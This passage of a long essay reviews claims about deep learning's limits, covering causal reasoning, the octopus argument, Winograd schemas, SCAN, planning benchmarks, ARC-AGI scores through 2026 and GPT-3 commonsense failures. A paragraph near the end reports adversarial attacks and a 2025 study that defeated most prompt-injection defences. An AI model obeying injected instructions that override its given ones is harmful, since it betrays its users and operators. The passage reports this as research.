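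Questions on the top rung concern particular people. One example is how many of the 4,830 patients who died without the drug would have survived with it. The answer is the 105 who were resistant, or about 2%. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to those same patients if they had taken the drug.

Now suppose that the records show only who took the drug and who survived. They are equally consistent with the story about resistance and with a world without resistance, in which the drug raises everyone's chance of survival from 32% to 74%. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost any system of causes, even perfect data from one rung leave some questions on the higher rungs open, because a different system fits the same data and gives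 different answers. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

The theorem also applies to neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built a type of network that can represent any causal system, and showed that training it on observations still doesn't determine the effects of interventions, because many versions of the network fit the observations equally well but predict different effects.

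The theorem does not show that machines cannot learn about causes. In a footnote, Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since a few assumptions are often enough to allow causal conclusions from observational data. An analyst who knows that resistance is the only confounder, and can measure it, can compute the drug's true effect from the records with the formula above. The theorem also applies to people. A doctor who had the records but knew nothing else about the drug could not determine its effect either.

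### When the data are text

Pearl made a careful version of his claim and a careless one. He and the science journalist Dana Mackenzie gave the careful version in *The Book of Why*. As Xia and colleagues quote it, deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. This has held so far, and the theorem more or less guarantees that it will continue to hold. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) dropped the conditions. They wrote that machine learning programs couldn't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise, and that a machine could not understand such things "whatever volumes of data" it analysed. If the test is getting the answer right, that version is refuted, since any current chatbot can explain that the rooster doesn't make the sun rise.

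The careful version of the argument still holds because it doesn't cover language models, which learn from reports of many experiments without performing any. A report of a clinical trial describes what happened when doctors assigned a drug at random, so it carries information from the second rung, intervention. The sentence "If she had caught the earlier train, she would have lived" carries information from the third, counterfactuals.

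Pearl has said so himself. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked for his reaction to ChatGPT, he replied that he had had to reconsider his proof, because he had not taken into account that training text might itself contain causal information. The restrictions of the ladder, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". It is an unusually plain concession, and it came within a year of ChatGPT's release. (Yann LeCun's claim about objects on tables also turned on what text leaves out.)

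Networks can get above the lowest rung by acting as well as by reading. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves and observes the results. Pearl placed it "at level one and three-fourths" because, he argued, a chess program that has tried two moves can infer nothing about a third. That seems too harsh, because chess networks routinely evaluate moves in positions they have not encountered before. Passive training can even teach a network how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to imitate records of an expert's experiments. When the networks could act, they ran experiments to find causal links that had never appeared in their training data, then used those links.

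### Reciting causes and working them out

Pearl still doubted that ChatGPT had a causal model. He tested it on an example from *The Book of Why*, in which two riflemen fire at a captain's signal and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT began with remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl called an "A+ answer". But he predicted that it "won't generalize" and would need prompting from scratch for another problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations.

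*Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) turned this suspicion into a hypothesis. Text contains statements about causes, and these statements are correlated with one another, so a model could answer causal questions correctly by learning which statements go together. In the paper's tests, the models of the time did even this poorly.

High scores on familiar questions can't establish whether text gives a model causal knowledge. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used measurements. But GPT-4 saw only the names of the quantities, and the researchers found that it had memorised part of the dataset. It also scored 92% on questions about what would have happened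 if events had gone differently.

*CLadder* (2023), by Jin, Chen and colleagues, is a harder test, with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three rungs. Each question gives the probabilities needed to work out the answer. Some questions used invented words, so a model could not rely on what it had read about the subject. GPT-4 got 62% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a prompt that led it through the steps of a formal causal analysis, it got 70% right.

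GPT-4 did worse on pure deduction. If A and C each correlate with B but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then under standard assumptions A and C must both be causes of B. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on problems of this kind. GPT-4 scored about 29 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while random guessing scored about 20. Extra training on similar problems raised some models' scores a lot, but the scores fell when the researchers renamed the variables, as one would expect if the models were repeating patterns from their training text rather than reasoning. According to *Causality in the time of LLMs*, researchers at a 2023 conference on causality broadly agreed that language models were not yet capable of causal reasoning. They planned to ask the question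 again a year later because they thought the answer might soon change.

Later models improved, at least on problems of this kind. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering on the correlation problems. They did much better than earlier models without any special help, and splitting the task into stages nearly tripled the scores of conventional methods. Current models also solve the firing squad problem and its medical equivalents without coaching, so Pearl's prediction that ChatGPT's successes would not carry over applies to the 2023 model but has little bearing on its successors.

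A model can still predict very well without finding the cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the forces acting on the planets, and looked for the law that best described its outputs. They got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravitation, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had only the kind of data Pearl had in mind in 2018, observations without experiments or text about physics, and it failed much as he would have expected.

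Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) counts against this argument. It proves that any agent that chooses nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If we accept this, whether a language model has a causal model depends on the range of changes under which it still chooses well, and it can have one without anyone building it in.

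In 2018 Pearl expected people to program models of reality into machines first, perhaps within ten years, and machines to propose and refine their own models only afterwards. He said the next step would be "a robot scientist that would plan an experiment" and find new answers to open questions. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Robin*. Robin, a group of language-model agents, searched the literature on a common cause of blindness, proposed drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested a follow-up experiment. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate treatment. Although people did all the laboratory work and the drug is a long way from being a cure for the disease, Robin reached this result without anyone first writing a causal model of the eye for it.

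### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) responded to claims that language models such as Google's BERT "understood" text. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form here means the marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. The paper won an award at the field's main conference. It followed two years of argument on Twitter, which Julian Michael recounts in his essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

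Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

At first A notices nothing. A mentions a pretty sunset, and O produces a plausible remark about lava lamps. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks. O has never seen rope or a coconut and cannot picture the device, but it can still pass by replying "Cool idea! Great job!" Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. O cannot offer anything useful, and A dies.

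Bender and Koller tried the emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019. One reply to the person with the stick was "You're not going to get away with this!", according to the slides of their talk, included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*. Bender and Koller added other tests, and together these tests give their argument consequences that readers can check.

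| What a system trained only on form could not do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful comments on a new device such as the catapult | Refuted | Models find faults in unfamiliar designs and suggest repairs. |
| Help someone who faces a bear with only sticks | Refuted | Models suggest sensible ways to use the sticks, and usually advise backing away first. |
| Work out "three plus five" | Refuted | GPT-3 could add much larger numbers. |
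| State the output of a Java program after training on nothing but Java code | Held so far | Nobody seems to have run this test at full scale. |
| Pick out a coconut from a set of objects | Held so far | Models that recognise coconuts have trained on pictures. |

GPT-3 learned from text alone. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen gave it Bender and Koller's prompts, and several of its replies about the bear were usable advice. A defender of the argument could object that current chatbots are poor evidence, because developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

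The evidence from arithmetic is even clearer. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do simple sums, but OpenAI published its GPT-3 results in May 2020, weeks before they gave their talk. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model cannot have simply memorized the answers. It did much worse with five digits, which suggests that it had learned an unreliable method.

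The Java test differs from the others in how much its conditions matter. Bender and Koller imagined a system that had seen only code, never its output. They agreed that the test was unfair, and used it to ask what made it so. Real training text also includes comments, tutorials and printed results. After training on such text, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 81% of the short Python functions in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) when it reasoned step by step.

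The prediction about the bear failed because a language model learns from far more text than the conversation in the story, in which two people might never have mentioned bears. Its training text comes from millions of people, who have written about bears, sticks, rope, knots, weight and injury in great detail. Even a reader who could not recognise a bear could learn much about how these things behave from that text.

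*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials by Michael Guerzhoy, suggests how the octopus, O, might even connect words to things outside language. O lives in the sea, so it feels the tides. If certain words on the cable rise and fall in frequency with the tides, O can guess what they refer to, and then work out the words for the moon and the stars. Without such clues, O might use physical and mathematical constants instead, since π is the same for an octopus as for a human. Endless theories would still fit the messages, so O would have to prefer the simplest. That preference is an extra assumption of the kind the causal hierarchy theorem allows.

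### A board inside the network

The octopus argument is also about what is inside a network, which researchers can examine directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. Each transcript was a list of squares, such as "D3, C5". The training data did not include the board, the rules or any indication that the lists came from a game.

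The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorization could not explain this, because the model still made almost no errors on games with one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers retrained it without those games. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

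A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped, then checked which moves it predicted. Measured against the altered board, the new predictions had about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 for the original predictions. The method worked even for boards that cannot arise in a legal game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the model represented the board more simply than it had seemed, recording each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

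A network trained only on form can build a working model of what produced the text, but that model may not be a good one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers included many streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

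Othello is also an easy case, because a list of moves determines the exact position, whereas no amount of conversation determines the state of two islands. The researchers, who knew about boards and discs, supplied the interpretation that a pattern of activity stood for a black disc on C3. The network's structure matches the board, but it would match anything else with the same structure equally well. Bender and Koller would say that the missing link to the actual board is what they meant by meaning.

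### Whether the machine "really" understands

Whether this reply works depends on how one reads their definition of understanding, which is recovering what a speaker intended from an expression and its context. If the definition describes performance, it can be tested, and current agents often meet it, for example by writing the program a person had in mind when the request was vague. If it requires a real connection to the world that the words are about, the central claim is true almost by definition, because a system that has only ever had form lacks that connection. No behaviour could then count against the claim, so it cannot be scored.

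The phrase "stochastic parrot" belongs mainly to the second reading. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which is mostly about the costs and social harms of large models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. The word "haphazardly" is a claim about performance, and it does not fit a model that can write a long working program. Whether such a model works without any reference to meaning depends on how one defines meaning.

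Unlike Pearl, Bender has not softened her position. In slides from a talk to linguists, Bender (2024) grants that the distribution of words gives clues to which words are similar in meaning and to much else, including people's biases, but maintains that it gives "nothing like understanding". She and Koller also offer an explanation for why chatbots seem to understand. In their octopus story, A, an active listener, makes sense of O's messages. This explains "Cool idea! Great job!" very well and is a good reason to distrust one's impressions of a chatbot. But it can't explain a correct sum or a working program, because whether a sum is correct or a program works doesn't depend on the listener's interpretation.

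In their slides, they also leave room for systems that learn from more than form, and recommend building datasets that tie language to reality and interaction. Developers have since done a good deal of this. Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes note in *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) that some philosophers and linguists now argue that the training of at least some language models goes beyond form, while others reject the original argument outright. Piantadosi and Hill, for example, hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, as with "postulate", a word we understand without being able to point to a postulate.

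Ohmer and colleagues tested part of the dispute without settling what meaning is. If a model understands a question, its answer should not depend on the wording. They had GPT-3.5 translate or paraphrase questions, then compared its answers to the original and reworded versions. The answers often differed, even when the model's translation was good. That inconsistency is a failure of understanding by almost anyone's definition, and the same test can be run on later models.

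## Tests built to show a limit

Some researchers wrote tests that they expected deep learning to fail, either because they doubted it or because they wanted to measure it carefully. Later readers can learn more from a test than from an argument, because anyone can run the test on newer systems. But a low score describes only the systems tested. Predicting that later networks will also fail is a separate claim, and not all of the people who designed these tests made it.

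### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, because he thought it rewarded deception and evasive chatter. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he published with Davis and Morgenstern in 2012, proposed questions about pronouns instead. In one, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

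Each test contains one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a trick such as always choosing the nearer noun is right only half the time. Levesque and his co-authors also rejected pairs with giveaway words. For example, they rejected a question about whether the women or the pills in a sentence were pregnant, because a program could learn from ordinary text that only women can be, and answer without understanding the sentence.

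Levesque and colleagues believed these precautions made the test "Google-proof". As long as the answers were not on the web, they wrote, "a large corpus of English text would likely not help much". The test is named after Terry Winograd, who devised an older example in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. The test's designers called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could settle who "they" were. So these designers did predict a limit on any method that relies on patterns in text.

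Early results supported the prediction. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58% of the questions right, not much better than guessing. In 2018, systems built on Google's BERT did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gives the most common answer. In May 2019, a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people. Developers had trained both models on very large amounts of text and then on pronoun questions, which for the second model included about 44,000 written by online workers.

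This history comes from a review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Its five authors include Marcus and two of the three authors from 2012. They admit that the result went against their "expectations and predictions". They had assumed that a machine would have to work out what "it" refers to the way people do, by using common sense, so a correct answer looked like a sign of common sense.

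In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned the test's designers in an email that it would inspire clever engineering tricks and bring nobody closer to understanding. The same year, the language researcher Ed Hovy warned them that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

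The forecast that text would not help was wrong. Kocijan and colleagues still deny that passing the test shows common sense, and they suggest more demanding tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They did not predict that networks would fail at these tasks, and people now routinely use language models for both.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

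Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed SCAN in 2017 to test something close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's old argument that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. SCAN is a small artificial language of commands, and a network has to turn each command into a list of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

Lake and Baroni tried recurrent networks, then the usual design for machine translation. When they divided the commands between training and testing at random, the networks were almost perfect. Lake and Baroni then made a training set that contained "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of phrases but "jump" only on its own. Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the word "jump" can carry out "jump twice". The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also did badly when the test required longer sequences of actions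 than those in the training set.

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni concluded that the ability to generalize systematically was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks". Their measurement was sound, but their conclusion cannot be scored as a forecast because it was about the networks of 2017. They did not predict that the failure would last, and even hoped that networks with this ability would improve machine translation.

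Follow-up experiments gave mixed results. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), João Loula, Baroni and Lake withheld combinations such as "jump around right" from training but included each of the words in other phrases. The networks generalized considerably better, though still not as if they had learned the rule. Convolutional networks, a design more common in image recognition, also did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised the concern that a network might do well on SCAN without generalizing in any strong sense.

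Researchers later raised the scores in several ways. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network with separate parts for word order and word meaning, which did substantially better on the "jump" commands. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got an existing language model to score at least 99% on every version of SCAN. They gave it 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones before translating it. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the same model got only 16% of the longer commands right. This suggests that it hadn't memorized the answers, although it might have seen them, since SCAN had been on the web since 2017.

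Lake and Baroni themselves published another solution in 2023. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and meanings, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do. Only the training had to change, so the 2017 result did not prove a lasting limit on neural networks.

### Stacking blocks

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. By 2022 some researchers were claiming that language models could plan, usually based on everyday tasks. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University objected that a model can handle such tasks by retrieving something it has read. The group built a test from puzzles with exact rules, in which a program checks every plan.

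*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four coloured blocks. The red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The model can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4 also took the red block off the blue one unnecessarily, but its plan worked, so it counted as correct.

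InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, solved 41 of 600 such problems. GPT-4, which the group added in a 2023 revision, solved 206. When the researchers supplied a list of actions and asked only how the blocks would be arranged afterwards, InstructGPT was right 4 times out of 600.

The first version of the paper was titled "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan". The revision calls models ineffective at this kind of reasoning "as of right now" and presents the test as a marker of progress. Neither statement is a forecast. Kambhampati and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that standard language models cannot plan by themselves and need an outside program to check their proposals. That was a claim about the architecture, but it falls outside the period this report covers.

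Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder version. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most 5 blocks, while theirs have up to 477 and can need more than a thousand steps. They wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds and did not let the models use tools. They also made a second set in which random strings replaced every meaningful name, so that words like "truck" or "drive" could not help a model. Conventional planning programs ignore the names, so they score the same on both sets.

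| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because OpenAI trained it specifically on reasoning problems. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves has been refuted. The older programs still have large advantages for practical work. They usually need seconds on a single processor, while a language model needs a large cluster of expensive chips. They also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, and they easily beat Gemini on some kinds of puzzle, such as directing planetary rovers.

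### Three versions of ARC

Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, around the distinction he drew in his 2017 essay between local and extreme generalization. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to fill every space enclosed by a green outline with yellow. The rule changes from task to task, so a program that has only memorized old rules should do badly.

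In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear to be within reach of any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. This was a fair assessment at the time. In the first public contest, a year later, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and GPT-3 could not solve any.

ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the contests, has since published two more versions.

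| Version | What the solver faces | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Under 5% (early 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% in a more generous one (December 2026) |

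The best contest score on the original puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). Several leading teams kept training their networks on each puzzle's example pairs during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

AI systems also reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year. The contest winner in November 2025 scored 24% on a budget of about 20 cents per task, and IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about 53% a month later. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

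Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the top entries, which he built on an openly available language model. Several agents separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and another agent inspects their work and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design and training rather than to any single component.

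In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people need when they first play the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By July 2026, the best verified score was still only 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

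Some of that failure had little to do with the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let the model retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It also wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

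ARC Prize made a prediction of sorts at the end of 2025, when it put the words "New ideas still needed" next to the winning score of 24%. If this meant that making the same models larger would not be enough, it has held so far. ARC Prize (2025) counts models that reason before answering as an invention on a par with language models, and also credits programs that refine an answer over many rounds. But Frieder's result makes it harder to say which new idea was needed. If the prediction meant that something other than deep learning would have to do the reasoning, the 2026 scores refute it.

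Supporters of hybrid systems can point to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, in which Case and Danger describe a symbolic program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with the winning network of 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. That result is impressive for the cost, but far below what language models that write their own programs achieved the same year.

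ARC Prize treats each version of its ARC-AGI test as a measure of the remaining gap between people and machines, and replaces it when the gap closes. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. A low first score on it would be weak evidence of a lasting limit, because models took five years to do well on the original version, less than a year on the second and less than six months on the third.

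### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A system can get a high score without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. The answers may have leaked into its training data, which researchers call contamination. The questions may contain a pattern that gives away the answer, which the network learns to use as a shortcut. Or developers may have trained the system on thousands of similar questions, so that it has learned little beyond the test. Skeptics often raise these objections when a system passes, and they were partly right about some of the early passes.

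Some Winograd schemas could be solved by shortcuts despite the precautions. Kocijan and colleagues describe a check in which 37 of the 273 standard sentences proved solvable by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the question is what has to be repaired. Roofs get repaired far more often than trees do. These 37 sentences can't explain a score of 90.1%. Even if the model got all of them right by word association, it must have got about 89% of the others right too.

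Another group changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to rule out such help, and the scores of the 2019 systems dropped significantly. Those systems had learned less common sense than their original scores suggested. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the original scores, because one model also scored 89% in 2019 on a version whose test sentences came from an unpublished collection. The group tested only systems with extra training on pronoun questions, so its results have little bearing on later models without that training.

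The planning tests deal with contamination more directly, because the tasks were new and the random names hid their subject. Gemini's written reasoning still regularly identified four of the eight kinds of task as familiar puzzles from their structure alone, but never the other four. With the random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. If its success came from memory, its score should have fallen much further on the kinds it didn't recognise.

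ARC's main protection is secrecy. Contest entries run without internet access on puzzles the organisers have never published. Scores on public puzzles can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.78% on games that ARC Prize keeps back. Zeng and colleagues' 99% was also on the public games, and they reran the games that went badly with a second model and kept the better result. Scores from large commercial models call for further caution because these models run on their developers' computers, so the organisers have to send the puzzles out. The contest entries avoid this problem, and the best scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

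Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a model can be trained on similar ones. OpenAI, for instance, trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles. That weakens the case that o3 could handle any unfamiliar puzzle, but o3's result still refutes a claim that networks cannot learn to solve such puzzles at all.

Small networks trained from scratch provide a useful check, because web text can't have leaked anything to them. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles and none of the hidden answers. It solved 44% of the original public test puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are far below those of the best systems, but Vakde's network learned from only about a thousand puzzles, nearly all with different rules.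 In 2017 Chollet thought that a network would need examples that densely covered every possibility.

### The weakness that lasted

In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported a fault in image networks that researchers are still trying to fix. They took photographs that a network classified correctly, such as one of a school bus, and computed tiny changes to the pixels that would increase the network's error. The altered picture of the bus looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it an ostrich. Many of these altered pictures, now called adversarial examples, also fooled other networks, including some trained on different photographs.

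Szegedy and colleagues offered a tentative explanation, without claiming to have found a permanent limit, and suggested that training networks on the altered pictures might help. It does help, up to a point. On a standard set of small photographs, the best defended network of 2024 classified about 74% correctly when an attacker could change every pixel slightly. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

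Many other defences failed soon after publication. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly.

Developers can improve a network until it passes a fixed test, but an attacker chooses the input after seeing the defence and needs only one that works. A system can therefore be right on nearly every ordinary input and still fail whenever someone wants it to. Even a very strong system can have this weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could beat the program, but it had learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged badly.

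Language models have a similar weakness, since a carefully worded input can lead them to ignore their instructions. In October 2025 researchers from several AI companies and universities tested 12 recent defences against such inputs. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Robustness against a determined attacker remains unsolved in December 2026, 13 years after a network was shown to mistake an altered image of a school bus for an ostrich.

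## Predictions drawn from single striking failures

Some of the best-known claims about what neural networks lack rest on a few questions that one model answered badly. Between 2020 and 2022, several prominent researchers published or imagined such questions and argued that neural networks lacked something basic. Later models answered nearly all of the same questions correctly, most of them within three years.

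### Grape juice and a bathing suit

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who helped design the Winograd test, criticised GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran their prompts. Each prompt was the start of a little story for GPT-3 to continue. The article included six failures.

| Start of the story, shortened | How GPT-3 continued |
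|---|---|
| You add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. | "You are now dead." |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway. | You cut the door in half with a table saw. |
| A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court. |
| You left your clothes at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes." |
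| Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one. | Janet says she will get him a top. |
| You stir your lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. | Someone founds the Cremation Association of North America. |

Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had learned which words go together but nothing about the world. They suggested that "You are now dead" often follows phrases like "you can't smell anything" in stories. They concluded that more data would make the language more fluent, but that it "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

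Davis and Marcus had run many more prompts than these six. Their *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) gives the full count for 2020 as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Even that count doesn't measure how often GPT-3 made sense in general, because, as they openly said, they had written the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 handled well.

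In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the six printed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus responded by running 80 of their examples on the same version. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, although the mistakes were less bizarre. One example asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had given the correct answer, seven, in 2020, but the newer version gave five.

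Davis and Marcus also objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. This is a good objection because a model's answers are partly random. If a model gets each question right half the time, it will correctly answer about half of the questions it failed when retested, even if the model hasn't changed.

In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested OpenAI's new model on 15 of Marcus's published prompts, including those Alexander had retested, and the model answered all of them correctly. Chance does not explain this result, since coin-flip guesses would all be right only about once in 33,000 attempts. In Davis and Marcus's careful count, the success rate had risen by only five percentage points in two years, which gave little warning of GPT-4's result nine months later.

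Most of what Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 described GPT-3, so we can't score it as a forecast. Their remark about trustworthy intelligence has held so far, since people still have to check models' output. But if they meant that models trained on text would keep failing questions like these six, they were wrong.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had won a Turing Award for helping to create deep learning, but he doubted how much a model could learn from text alone. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves if you push the table. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it were as powerful as a "GPT-5000." He was predicting a failure, not reporting a wrong answer from any model.

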